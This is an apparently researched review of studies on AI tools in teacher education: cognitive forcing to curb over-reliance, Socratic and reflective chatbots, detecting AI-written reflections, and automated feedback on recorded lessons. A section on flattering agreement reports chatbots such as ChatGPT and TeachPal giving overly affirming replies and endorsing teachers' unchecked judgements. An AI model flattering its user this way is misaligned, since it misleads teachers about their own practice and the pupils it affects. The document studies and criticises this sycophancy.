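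Cognitive forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with cognitive forcing. People caught more bad advice with cognitive forcing, but they probably also rejected a little more good advice, which roughly offset the gain.

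The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. The benefit varied with personality. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% fully correct answers. The rest went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance, although they also got better at spotting the ingredient. If teachers are similar, cognitive forcing may be least helpful to those who are least inclined to check.

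### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a different account of why people accept wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people check an answer when what they stand to gain seems worth the effort, though they may not weigh the two consciously.

In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, with the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve by eye, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no reliable difference.

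Making the explanation harder to use removed the benefit. When the researchers wrote the same route out as "left, up, right", people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

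The same reasoning applies to a quiz. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI-written quiz in five is flawed, that a flawed quiz leads to 20 minutes of reteaching, and that a careful check catches three flawed quizzes in four. Checking then saves an average of 3 minutes of reteaching per quiz (1/5 × 3/4 × 20).

| Situation | Quizzes with a flaw | Average saving from a check | Time a check takes | Worth it for the teacher? |
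|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quiz | 1 in 5 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Better AI | 1 in 20 | 45 seconds | 2 minutes | No |
| Better AI, easier check | 1 in 20 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Better AI, quiz used in four classes | 1 in 20 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |

A lecture on vigilance won't change the sum. A tool that shows the likely mistake beside each question might, because it shortens the check.

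In practice, this calculation is unreliable because teachers don't know how often the AI is wrong and because its mistakes also affect other people. If the fractions quiz fails to reveal a misunderstanding, the teacher never spends the 20 minutes reteaching, and the children carry the mistake into next year. Teachers who weigh only their own time will therefore check less than their pupils need them to.

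The maze explanations were also unusually helpful because the researchers designed them to reveal every mistake. A chatbot's explanation of its own lesson plan doesn't show errors as clearly as a maze route that runs through a wall, and GPT-4's explanations barely changed accuracy in Chen's experiment with tutors.

### Critiques beside AI output

Most AI tools now produce text, which people can't simply mark right or wrong. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) proposed building critiques into such tools to keep people thinking, but left open when the critiques should appear and what form they should take. Microsoft Research soon tested one version in *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 24 spreadsheet users drew up a shortlist, either of charities applying for grants or of bad films for a family evening. An AI suggested criteria, such as how specific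 a charity's proposal was. Half the participants also saw a "provocation" beside each criterion, a critique of at most two sentences. One might point out that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

Provocations had no statistically significant effect on how much the shortlists varied between people, how often participants reflected aloud, how reflective they said they had been, or how much they trusted the system. The shortlists did vary more with provocations in both tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the typical similarity for charities was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without, and for films it was 0.55 with and 0.77 without. With 12 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects.

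Drosos and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from what participants said and did, that provocations can make people think critically. They acknowledge that their investment in improving critical thinking risked biasing them towards the version with provocations, and they discarded many of their initial themes after looking for other interpretations. The study is most useful for what it suggests about when people notice provocations, which depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much the person knew, whether they could act on the critique, and whether they felt responsible for the result. A teacher planning Monday's lesson late on Sunday evening feels responsible but has little time, so they are more likely to notice a critique of a specific faulty question than one about whether the quiz suits the class.

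*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) also argues for tailoring critiques to a field. In teaching, a critique of a fractions quiz would draw on knowledge of how children misunderstand fractions, and current models have plenty of this knowledge. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes would be the same for every quiz, so it wouldn't help a teacher judge a particular one.

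### Questions about the AI's plan

A later, larger experiment, also involving Microsoft Research, asked people to examine how the AI had approached a task before they judged the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in July and August 2025, such as analysing customers' reviews of an app. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a list of steps and a draft based on them. For three of the tasks, the researchers had told GPT-4o to include a fault, such as omitting an essential step.

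Participants first rated how ready the draft was to use. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified the assumption behind it, either from a short list or in their own words. Another named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the draft again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted fault.

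In the fractions lesson, one step might be "End with five questions comparing fractions that have the same denominator". This assumes that children who answer correctly understand how to compare fractions. A teacher who puts that assumption into words is close to noticing that the questions don't test fractions with different denominators. But participants could meet the tool's requirement by clicking any option on the list, correct or not.

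Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because although people who answered that question relied on faulty drafts less than people who answered the what-if question, neither group differed reliably from people who got no question. The comparison with no question matters most to a school deciding whether to add such questions to a tool.

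In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, the question about assumptions seems to do harm. The odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered it as for people who had no question (odds ratio 0.45). But this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. It also makes the tasks with faults look easier, although people did worse on them, and makes open-minded people look less accurate. All three oddities would disappear if the analysis had accidentally predicted *inaccurate* feedback. In that case, the question about assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. This is only a guess, and until somebody confirms or rules out a mistake, the experiment is poor evidence for either a gain or a harm.

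### Three questions before the final answer

The largest reported gain comes from *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026). In March and April 2026, 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university worked through 24 multiple-choice problems on logic, data and the credibility of claims. Everyone recorded an answer first. A third of the students then confirmed or changed it without ChatGPT, a third could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4), and a third could consult ChatGPT but also had to answer three reflective questions before their final answer. These students had to give their own reason for the answer, identify which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence and not just fluency, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

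| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched wrong advice | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final answers correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Confidence in final answer, out of 100 | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Time per task with AI | – | 86 seconds | 105 seconds |

Taken at face value, 18 extra seconds per task prevented more than a third of the over-reliance. The result also suggests that recording one's own answer first isn't enough, because the students who did only that still ended up with most of ChatGPT's wrong answers. This step may have helped somewhat, but every group did it, so there is no comparison to show whether it did. The 62.4% will also include some students who had made the same mistake before they opened ChatGPT.

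The questions reduced over-reliance much more than they improved accuracy. ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the problems, so with the questions students accepted about 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 tasks, but they got fewer than 3 more answers right. Presumably they sometimes replaced ChatGPT's wrong answer with another wrong one or rejected correct advice, much as in the meal experiment.

The reported figures also don't fit together. Ren states that students with ChatGPT alone matched its final answer on 59% of tasks. Out of 100 tasks, ChatGPT was wrong on about 34, and students accepted its answer on 21 of those, so they followed correct advice on 38. Even if they were right on all 13 tasks where they rejected wrong advice, they would have had at most 51 correct answers, not the reported 72. The figures for the group with the three questions have the same problem. At least one of the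 figures must be wrong, and GPT-5.4's score of two-thirds on short multiple-choice problems is also surprisingly low. The fall in over-reliance may hold up once the figures are corrected, but the study needs to be repeated before anyone builds a tool based on it.

### Dislike and habit

People don't necessarily like the designs that help them. When the AI was wrong, participants in the meal experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, they rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex, but their lower ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. People who enjoy effortful thinking showed the clearest dislike of these designs, though they also gained the most.

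Users can also rate a feature as helpful when it doesn't reliably improve their accuracy. Participants in Ghosh's experiment found two sets of questions more helpful than one, although the combination didn't make them reliably more accurate. In separate interviews, one person complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and another found the question about assumptions more annoying than helpful when the AI's reasoning was already clear. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction could easily remove questions that help users and keep some that don't.

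Even a design that works in an experiment may stop working once people get used to it. Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, warns that when questions are predictable, users can start to dismiss them as obstacles and only appear to reflect. The experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens. The meal task took about 15 minutes, Ren's about 43 minutes and Ghosh's about an hour, whereas a teacher might meet the same three questions several times a week for a year. Teachers could learn to type "fine" without thinking, just as most people have learnt to dismiss cookie notices without reading them.

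Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only in the small share of cases where an interruption is likely to improve the decision. For teachers, these might be the first lesson on a new topic or a test that several classes will take. A tool could skip the interruption when the teacher wants a worksheet reformatted.

### Why lesson plans are a harder case

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Even in the meal task, a formula combining carbohydrates and flavour determined the best ingredient swap. But lesson planning has no single right answer, and twenty good teachers might write twenty different fractions lessons. A teacher who keeps a plan that an expert would have changed hasn't necessarily relied on AI too much. The shortlisting task had no single right answer either, so Drosos and colleagues could measure only how much the lists varied. But more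 varied lesson plans could be better suited to their classes or just more erratic.

Recording one's own answer first also takes much less effort in an experiment than in lesson planning. Ren's students did it with one click, but a teacher would have to write the whole lesson plan. A planning tool has to request something smaller that still gives the teacher a basis for judging the AI's draft.

Other differences may favour these designs. A teacher who stops to think may remember that half the class was confused on Tuesday, whereas participants in the experiments had little beyond the screen to draw on. Teachers are also responsible for the result, while the participants had at most a small bonus at stake. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that people check more when the stakes are higher, teachers should need less prompting to check what matters, at least when they have time.

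### A planning tool that asks first

Before it writes the fractions lesson, an AI tool could require the teacher to answer two short questions about what pupils should be able to do by the end and what they might wrongly believe about fractions. The teacher might type that pupils should be able to say which of two fractions is larger and explain why, and that some think bigger digits make a bigger fraction.

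The tool keeps the teacher's words on the screen beside the draft. Next to each quiz question is a space for the answer that a child with this belief would give. Asked which is larger, 3/8 or 5/8, that child would choose 5/8, which is correct. After two or three such questions, the teacher can see that the quiz won't separate the children who understand from those who don't. The teacher has committed to a standard early and can check the draft against it in a few seconds per question. The AI could fill in the spaces even faster, but the teacher would then have another piece of output to accept.

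A teacher who doesn't know of any likely mistake will get stuck on the second question. The tool could then offer several to choose from, ideally after the teacher has made an honest attempt. An experienced teacher will recognise the ones that fit the class. A trainee may click the first on the list, but will at least have read about such mistakes before seeing the lesson. The tool can't distinguish a considered choice from a random one, and it would accept a vague entry such as "they'll find it hard", which gives the teacher nothing to check the quiz against.

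None of the experiments described here tested this combination. Forshaw recommends the general principle, called "Elicit Before Generating", and says the next step is to find out whether it works. The closest tools that teachers have tried are Concept Catalyst and ShaIA. Both have the teacher make choices before seeing the AI's questions or plans, but neither study could isolate the effect of choosing first.

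## AI that asks teachers reflective questions

One teacher in the Iranian trial of ChatGPT training said it helped when the chatbot asked why they had chosen an activity. Some AI tools ask such questions and do little else, usually after the lesson, when the teacher has a real event to explain. Most follow roughly the same order. The teacher describes something that happened, and the AI asks what the teacher saw, why it might have happened and what else could explain it. The teacher then decides what to do.

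Suppose the teacher in the fractions example kept the AI's quiz and the whole class got full marks. The next day, 11 of the 28 children write that 1/5 is larger than 1/3, and the teacher tells a chatbot that the class has forgotten the lesson. The chatbot asks what the children wrote in the quiz. The teacher checks and replies that they always chose the fraction with the larger top number, which was always right. The chatbot then asks what a child would have to believe to get the quiz right and today's question wrong. The teacher answers that the child would have to believe bigger numbers make bigger fractions, and that the quiz couldn't have revealed this. When the chatbot asks for another explanation, the teacher says some children may have misread the question, and decides to have three of them explain their answers with paper strips before reteaching anything.

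A chatbot that offers a diagnosis immediately would have answered the first message by explaining that children often treat the parts of a fraction as whole numbers, and suggesting an activity. The diagnosis is probably right, and the exchange takes one minute instead of ten. But the teacher wouldn't have worked out why the quiz missed the problem, and might well use a similar quiz next month. Questions can't draw out knowledge a teacher doesn't have, though. A teacher who had never heard of this mistake might get stuck on the second question and would do better with an explanation.

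The same language model can ask a teacher reflective questions or write the reflection for them, depending on its instructions. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (2024) told its model to act as a strict Socratic philosopher and ask one short question that followed from the conversation. Peiris, in *AI for Reflective Practice*, contrasts two prompts that anyone could type into an ordinary chatbot. One asks it to write a reflective piece. The other tells it to act as a coach, ask one probing question at a time, challenge the user's assumptions and not write the reflection. A tired trainee using the coaching prompt can therefore get the chatbot to write the reflection after all by typing one sentence.

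The AI can also stop asking questions without being told to. *Can AI Teach Like Socrates?* examined conversations between 19 secondary pupils in Singapore and a physics chatbot. When pupils gave vague or off-topic answers, the chatbot tended to start explaining. Similarly, a teacher who keeps typing "not sure" might get a diagnosis instead of another question.

### A mentoring protocol built into software

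Angi Malderez, who writes about mentoring teachers, developed a fuller sequence for human mentors called Systematic Informed Reflective Practice. In outline, the teacher describes one event in detail before interpreting it, then looks for several possible explanations. The teacher compares these with other people's ideas, for instance from colleagues or research (the "informed" part), before deciding which is most likely and planning what to do. The mentor mostly listens and keeps the steps in order, so that teachers draw their own conclusions from their own experience.

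Designers have worked out how to build this protocol into software that sits between the teacher and a general language model. The teacher sees a conversation that follows the protocol's steps, while hidden processes imitate some of a mentor's unspoken thinking. One could check, for example, whether the teacher has started explaining an event before describing it. The software can also draw on curricula and teaching standards, but it writes materials only when the teacher delegates that work. Its instructions are partly based on ONSIDE, a framework meant to stop mentors from rushing to judge new teachers.

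Software is well suited to keeping the steps in order, and an AI is available even when a mentor would be teaching. But a human mentor has often watched the lesson or knows the class, while the AI has only what the teacher noticed and typed in. The designers also give only a theoretical explanation of why the protocol fits the way language models work, and do not test whether it helps teachers reflect better.

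One Japanese chatbot estimates how deeply a person is reflecting and uses the estimate to choose its next question, without showing it to anyone. In *Reliability of Generative AI Based Reflection Chatbot Using the 5Rs Model*, Kai, Wada and Suzuki (2026) found only moderate agreement on the level of each answer but strong consistency in how answers ranked. This reliability is probably good enough for choosing a question, but not for giving a trainee a mark.

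### What teachers and trainees say about it

*Beyond Automation* (Degen and Asanov, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between a questioning chatbot and an ordinary one. In the study, 65 trainee teachers in Germany used a chatbot to refine a research question rather than a lesson. For 36 of them, a Socratic chatbot asked guiding questions and had them clarify and justify their ideas. The other 29 used a chatbot without teaching instructions, which suggested wordings and gave direct answers. Trainees who used the Socratic chatbot reported significantly more support for critical, independent and reflective thinking.

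This result measures how the conversation felt to trainees rather than how well they thought. They could rate a chatbot highly for supporting their thinking just because they noticed that it kept asking questions. *AI-mediated instructional guidance* (Degen, 2026) also reports two independent raters' judgements of the research questions trainees produced. These seemed to improve with both chatbots, with no statistically detectable difference between the groups. Trainees rated the ordinary chatbot higher for speed and immediate usefulness, and interviews about the Socratic one revealed some initial irritation.

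The Socratic version may still have helped, because a study of 65 people could have detected only a fairly large difference in quality. Degen (2026) calls the work a feasibility study in *Using Socratic AI to Support Research Question Development Among Pre-Service Biology Teachers*. But Degen and Asanov overstate the findings when they suggest that the ratings challenge the idea that AI de-skills people, because trainees can feel well supported during a conversation with AI and be no better at thinking without it.

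A Turkish programme lasted much longer and combined several sources of feedback. *From Reflective Practice to Teacher Identity Development* (Erbay-Cetinkaya, 2026) followed final-year trainee English teachers at Trabzon University through 16 weeks that included school placements. Each week they wrote about a "critical incident", an event that seemed worth understanding. Another trainee and ChatGPT (the paper doesn't name the version) commented on it. The trainees could also discuss it in class, and they handed in a written reflection for expert feedback. They also observed lessons with a set focus and reflected on these without comments from peers or ChatGPT.

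Of the 39 trainees, 33 answered a questionnaire at the end. Twenty-six said that the observations, which did not involve AI, had made them notice things they used to miss. Only 15 said that analysing incidents had developed their reflective thinking, and that benefit could have come from ChatGPT, the other trainees, the expert or four months of regular writing. Ten trainees found their peers' feedback shallow, six were unhappy with ChatGPT's initial suggestions and two found the expert's feedback shallow. The researcher had designed the programme and known the trainees for two years, so the trainees may have been polite in some of their answers.

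The programme also showed that people can be asked to reflect too much. Five trainees struggled to find an incident worth writing about as the weeks went on. Thirteen thought that deep reflection could damage a teacher's confidence, and one had begun to doubt every step, even after doing something well. An AI that asks questions every evening could make both problems worse.

Trainees at Singapore's National Institute of Education (NIE) can get immediate AI feedback on reflections about their lessons, along with further questions. NIE's *Reflective Writing Feedback AI Assistant* (2026) reports that 90% of the trainees polled found the feedback useful and 86% said it motivated them to reflect more. NIE was reporting on its own tool, and it did not give the number of trainees polled or report a comparison group. One trainee said the tool had led to better results on assignments, but better results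 do not necessarily mean better teaching. One tutor praised the tool's effect on trainees, but that tutor had also added questions of their own.

Practising teachers in Norway were more ambivalent. *Support, Shortcut, or Risk?* (2026) analysed reflections written by schoolteachers and trainers from other organisations on a continuing education course at Nord University. Participants mostly used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot to improve their language, structure their writing, summarise course materials and clarify concepts. They consistently said that the analysis and judgement were their own, but worried that over-reliance could weaken their engagement. One weakness of this evidence is that participants used AI to help with their writing, so it may have helped with some of the passages about keeping one's own judgement.

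### When researchers score the reflections

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by scoring what people write. *Moving Beyond Review* (Neshaei, Davis and Käser, 2026) did this in a randomised trial with 93 trainee medical assistants in Switzerland. In one version of the writing tool, a chatbot running GPT-4o asked about an event at work, for example why it had gone well and what the trainee would do differently. It also collected the trainee's key ideas in a sidebar. In the other version, the same questions appeared in the same order with empty text boxes. Both groups then wrote a reflection, with AI feedback on its structure.

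The researchers scored depth from 0 to 1. They scored structure by counting how many of six elements, such as feelings and an action plan, the text contained.

| | Before | With the tool | Up to a week later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, chatbot | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Depth, text boxes | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Structure, chatbot | 2.1 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Structure, text boxes | 2.1 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

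The chatbot did no better than the boxes, and most of the gains had disappeared within a week. Students treated the conversation much like a form. Their replies shrank from an average of about 25 words in the first three messages to 8 in the last three. Only three students asked the chatbot anything, each time to clarify a term.

Even the gain during use may not reflect deeper thinking. The scoring scheme awarded points for reasons, skills used, similar situations and future changes, all of which the tool had just asked about. A student could do well by answering each question and copying the answers into the text. Students also wrote about an event that had gone well when using the tool, but about one that had gone wrong in the tasks before and after. The last column is a better test of whether they had learnt to ask themselves such questions. Mostly they hadn't, though one session of about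 50 minutes was perhaps too short to expect this.

*Promoting Reflection Skills of Pre-Service Teachers* (Hofmann, Daunicht and colleagues, 2025) studied 93 trainee teachers in Germany in the summer of 2024. The trainees wrote reflections on two case studies of problems in schools. After the first, each trainee got feedback from either a lecturer or ChatGPT 4.0, assigned at random. Scores on twelve criteria rose by about 0.4 SD, and the two groups' gains didn't differ significantly. The study had no group without feedback, so practice or an easier second case could also explain the rise.

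The ChatGPT group's scores were about 0.4 SD lower than the lecturer group's. Because of how the analysis handles time, this figure describes the first reflections, which trainees wrote before getting any feedback, so it doesn't show whose feedback was better. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that well-designed AI feedback can be at least as effective as feedback from experienced instructors, but a trial of this size can't rule out a moderate advantage for either.

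Neither trial's report mentions blinding the scorers to which group a text came from. Blinding would make the results more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show whether reflection changed what participants did at work. None of the studies described here used classroom observation to find out.

### Questions that decide what the problem is

The best description of a change in teaching comes from *Pause, Reflect, Dialogue*, Moladoost's account of her own practice as a doctoral researcher teaching seminars at the University of Warwick. She wrote notes for five minutes before and after each class. Once or twice a week, she shared excerpts with ChatGPT or Grok and invited it to ask her questions. In one note, she described her difficulty moving from informal chat to structured discussion, and the AI asked what helped her feel ready to make that shift. She then began asking students which idea from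 the reading had caught their attention, and felt that this balanced rapport with focus.

That was a useful question, but it assumed that the problem was the teacher's readiness. Perhaps the students hadn't done the reading or didn't know what the discussion was for. Every reflective question assumes something. If a chatbot asks the fractions teacher, "How could you make the quiz more challenging?", the teacher may think hard and replace 3/8 and 5/8 with 17/38 and 19/38, but the new quiz would have the same flaw. The question "What did the quiz let you find out?" assumes much less.

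TeachPal, a chatbot for trainee teachers, gives its own assessment and suggestions before it asks for any reflection. Shani and Adler's *Can Generative AI Mentor Pre-Service Teachers?* analysed 60 of its conversations with 15 trainee science teachers in Israel. After a simulated teaching situation, TeachPal rates how well the trainee supported self-regulated learning, in which pupils set goals and monitor their own progress. It then suggests better practices and acts out the situation using them. Finally, it asks the trainee to compare the two versions and explain their choices. The researchers left the first three stages out of their analysis because the trainees said so little in them.

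This makes sense for a course on self-regulated learning, but it would not help a trainee whose main difficulty was explaining the physics. Singapore's assistant also gives feedback within official frameworks, which could remind trainees of things they had missed or teach them to ignore anything the frameworks leave out.

A project in Abu Dhabi tries to avoid this by having the AI describe teaching without judging it. In *Using AI to Support Teacher Reflection* (2026), the teacher submits a lesson plan or other work, and the AI writes a "decision trace", an account of the decisions behind it. The teacher can accept or dispute this account and then discusses it. The project has not reported results yet. Describing a lesson also involves choosing what to include, and a description that listed the pizza slices, the card game and the quiz but not the denominators would not help the fractions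 teacher. Letting teachers dispute the account is a sensible precaution, though they may find it hard to dispute what it leaves out.

A teacher could also write down what the problem seems to be before opening the chatbot, then ask it for a different description of the same event. Moladoost wrote her own notes first, but still worried about relying on AI for questions instead of practising the discomfort of questioning herself. If teachers are to form a habit of questioning themselves, the AI's questions should be temporary. The Swiss students' scores fell when their questions stopped, so the habit doesn't seem to form quickly.

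Her experience also suggests that an AI's questions can be safer than its answers. When students were reluctant to take part in group work, she tried the AI's suggestion of awarding points for contributions, and participation fell.

### Agreement that flatters the teacher

Language models tend to agree with the people who use them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. One trainee in Trabzon complained of clichéd feedback that felt as if ChatGPT "was just trying to please me". Some of its suggestions were also too optimistic for the school. It wasn't easy, but the trainee eventually got decent responses by describing the school, classroom and pupils.

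Flattery is especially harmful in reflection because the AI usually has only the teacher's account of what happened. If a teacher writes that the class was lazy today and the chatbot replies that this must be frustrating, it has in effect endorsed a judgement it can't check. A colleague who had taught the same children that morning might have disagreed.

Shani and Adler describe TeachPal's replies as often generic or overly affirming. Their figures support the first description better. With the typical trainee, TeachPal affirmed an action or statement in only about 5% of its turns, although with one trainee it did so in 29%. It acknowledged what the trainee had said in about a third of its turns. Praise is more informative when a mentor points to the part that worked, but TeachPal named something specific that the trainee had done in no more than 9% of its turns with any trainee.

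Between 19% and 42% of each trainee's turns explained what had been done and why, but only 2% to 18% reflected on what had gone well or could have gone differently. The conversations also became repetitive, and one trainee told TeachPal, "We already answered that."

Telling the AI to challenge everything isn't a good solution either, because many of the Trabzon trainees worried about losing confidence. An AI can also be warm without flattering the teacher. The Japanese chatbot responds with empathy before each follow-up question to keep people engaged, and the question can still be hard. Evidence is probably the most useful thing an AI can ask for, such as what pupils said or wrote that supports the teacher's view. Asking for it can correct a teacher who thinks a poor lesson went well as well as one who thinks a decent lesson was a disaster.

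### Reflections that AI writes

A trainee can avoid this work by having AI write the reflection, as the trainee chemistry teachers who were given weekly reflective questions could have done. Peiris warns that AI will master reflection if it becomes a genre, and points out that students were already learning what "sounds reflective", with phrases such as "I realised that", before they learnt to examine their own practice.

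Markers don't seem able to tell AI-written reflections from students' own. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025) showed 28 medical educators four reflections each, written by students, by AI or by a mixture of the two. Depending on the reflection, educators correctly identified between 36% and 64% of the AI-written versions, about what guessing would achieve. *AI-informed healthcare pedagogy*, a review focused on dental education, cites research in which dental instructors also mistook AI-written reflections for students' work.

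A tutor who knows the trainee and has watched the lesson has more evidence for judging whether a reflection is the trainee's own. One of the Cork tutors had noticed that some reflective writing seemed detached from the trainee. But that impression doesn't prove that AI wrote the text, and a trainee can make AI's text more convincing by adding a few true details.

Detection software can also be misleading. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) used a detector called Pangram on essays from an Estonian university course. Because Pangram doesn't officially support Estonian, the researchers tested it on 25 human texts from before 2022, 25 reflections generated by GPT-5.5, and human texts that GPT-5.5 had lightly edited. They still expect errors in both directions, because AI text can pass as human if the prompt is good, and people who use AI a lot may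 start to write like it. Edited texts are difficult for another reason: a trainee who thought hard about a lesson and then had AI tidy the grammar has still reflected, even if a detector labels the text as AI.

Software can also score reflections to give quick, specific feedback. For example, a student could learn within seconds that their reflection ignores their teammates' point of view. Minish, Galster and Gilson (2026), in *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering*, used 1,518 responses from software engineering students to build a classifier for eight signs of reflection, such as reasoning and feelings. The classifier substantially outperformed general language models that were only given instructions, and on most of the signs it agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other.

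But a classifier that agrees with human markers will also share their blind spot, because both judge only the words. If one AI writes the reflection and another scores it, a trainee could get an excellent mark without having thought about the lesson. Conversely, a teacher who scribbles "all same denominators!! redo" on the quiz has understood what went wrong, but the note would score close to zero on most schemes.

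Minish and colleagues distinguish between assessing reflective writing and assessing what the reflection leads to. If students keep a journal about working with others, for instance, their teacher can check whether their teamwork improves. This takes longer than assessing the journal and is less certain, since teamwork may improve for other reasons.

Tutors can also ask about the text. *AI-informed healthcare pedagogy* suggests that educators probe and challenge reflections whether a person or an AI wrote them. Peiris proposes assessing conversations, recordings or logs that show how someone's thinking developed, but warns that students who see reflection as a performance will perform in any format. An answer to an unexpected question about one's own lesson is harder to fake. The fractions teacher's next quiz would also be good evidence if it included a question about whether 1/3 or 1/5 is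 larger and the teacher could explain why they chose that question.

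## AI feedback on lesson plans and recorded lessons

A reflective chatbot relies mostly on the teacher's account of a lesson, but a recording shows how long the teacher talked and which questions they asked. Several AI tools turn recordings into feedback. Others comment on a trainee's lesson plan or suggest what a tutor could say next, and they differ a lot in how much they leave the educator to work out.

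### From a recording to a report

Most tools that analyse lessons follow the same steps. The teacher records the lesson, often on a phone, and speech recognition software transcribes it. Classifiers, which are models trained on hand-labelled transcripts, then mark each line that contains a particular teaching move. The tool counts the marks and reports the totals, with links to the transcript.

One such move is the focusing question, which asks pupils to explain their thinking. "How do you know?" is a focusing question, but "Which is larger, 3/8 or 5/8?" isn't. Another move is uptake, in which the teacher builds on something a pupil has said.

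Automated feedback on recorded lessons can contain errors from both transcription and classification. In *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues report that the TeachFX app, which records and analyses lessons, transcribed on average only 41% of what students said. In a test, the classifier found 55% of the focusing questions, and 80% of the lines it marked were focusing questions. At those rates, a teacher who asked 20 focusing questions would see about 14 marks, 11 of them correct. The classifier's overall accuracy was 90%, but one that never marked anything would have been right about 75% of the time, because only a quarter of the researchers' examples were focusing questions.

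Even with a perfect count, the teacher would have to do most of the thinking. Suppose a child in the fractions lesson says, "5/8 is bigger, because 5 is bigger than 3." A classifier would probably mark this as student reasoning, and the answer is correct. The teacher still has to work out whether the child knows that the pieces are the same size or would also say that 1/5 is bigger than 1/3. A low number of questions may be a problem, or the lesson may have been spent on quiet practice. Teachers can use a finished worksheet without reading it, but they have to decide what a report like this means before they can teach from it, and they can easily ignore it.

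### The trial in Utah

Automated feedback had already changed teaching online. *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the tool M-Powering Teachers with 1,136 instructors on a programming course. Instructors who got an email reminder to look at their feedback increased their uptake of student ideas by 13%. The Utah trial, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023, was the first randomised test in ordinary classrooms that the researchers knew of. Its classifier used BERT, a small language model from 2018.

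All the teachers had TeachFX's standard reports. Half also had their focusing questions marked in the app and got a weekly email with a count of them, up to three of the best and some examples from other teachers. Two experienced coaches picked the best questions from those the classifier had found, so the feedback wasn't fully automatic. The comparison group still got the standard reports, so the trial shows only what the extra feedback added.

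| | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing questions per hour | 22.6 | +4.6 (20%) |
| Teacher's uptake of student ideas per hour | 3.8 | +0.3, not significant |
| Student reasoning per hour | 2.9 | +0.7, not significant |
| Students' share of talk | 16.0% | +0.1 points, not significant |

Teachers asked more of the kind of question they got feedback on, but the researchers found no discernible effect on anything else. The estimate for students' share of talk is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate for student reasoning is consistent with anything from a 10% fall to a 55% rise, which is too wide a range to conclude that the extra questions didn't increase it.

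Teachers opened between 53% and 65% of the feedback emails, depending on the week, but only 17% to 25% looked at the page that marked focusing questions in their own transcript. Many of those who changed their teaching must therefore have done so without studying the evidence closely. Seven of the interviewed teachers had been sent the emails, but only three were clearly aware of them. One described clicking through her own questions and checking how students had responded, which is much closer to reflection than reading a total is. Of all 13 teachers interviewed, 12 complained about transcript errors and nine said they were short of time.

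An earlier working paper, *Improving Teachers’ Questioning Quality through Automated Feedback*, reports a sample of 523 mathematics and science teachers, while the version in *Computers & Education* reports 224. The 523 were everyone in Utah who made a first recording during the trial and was randomly assigned. The analysis excluded those who turned out to teach other subjects, had no class of their own or made too few usable recordings. Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the researchers did the manual filtering without knowing who was in which group, and both groups kept recording at similar rates. The 20% therefore applies to mathematics and science teachers who kept using the app, not to everyone who tried it.

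### When a tool offers both evidence and advice

*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 1,030 volunteer tutors on Schoolhouse.world, a free online platform, in spring 2024. Most were high school students who taught small groups preparing for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. After most sessions, two-thirds of the tutors got statistics on who had talked and up to three excerpts from their own transcript. Roughly every other time, they also got suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on what to do differently.

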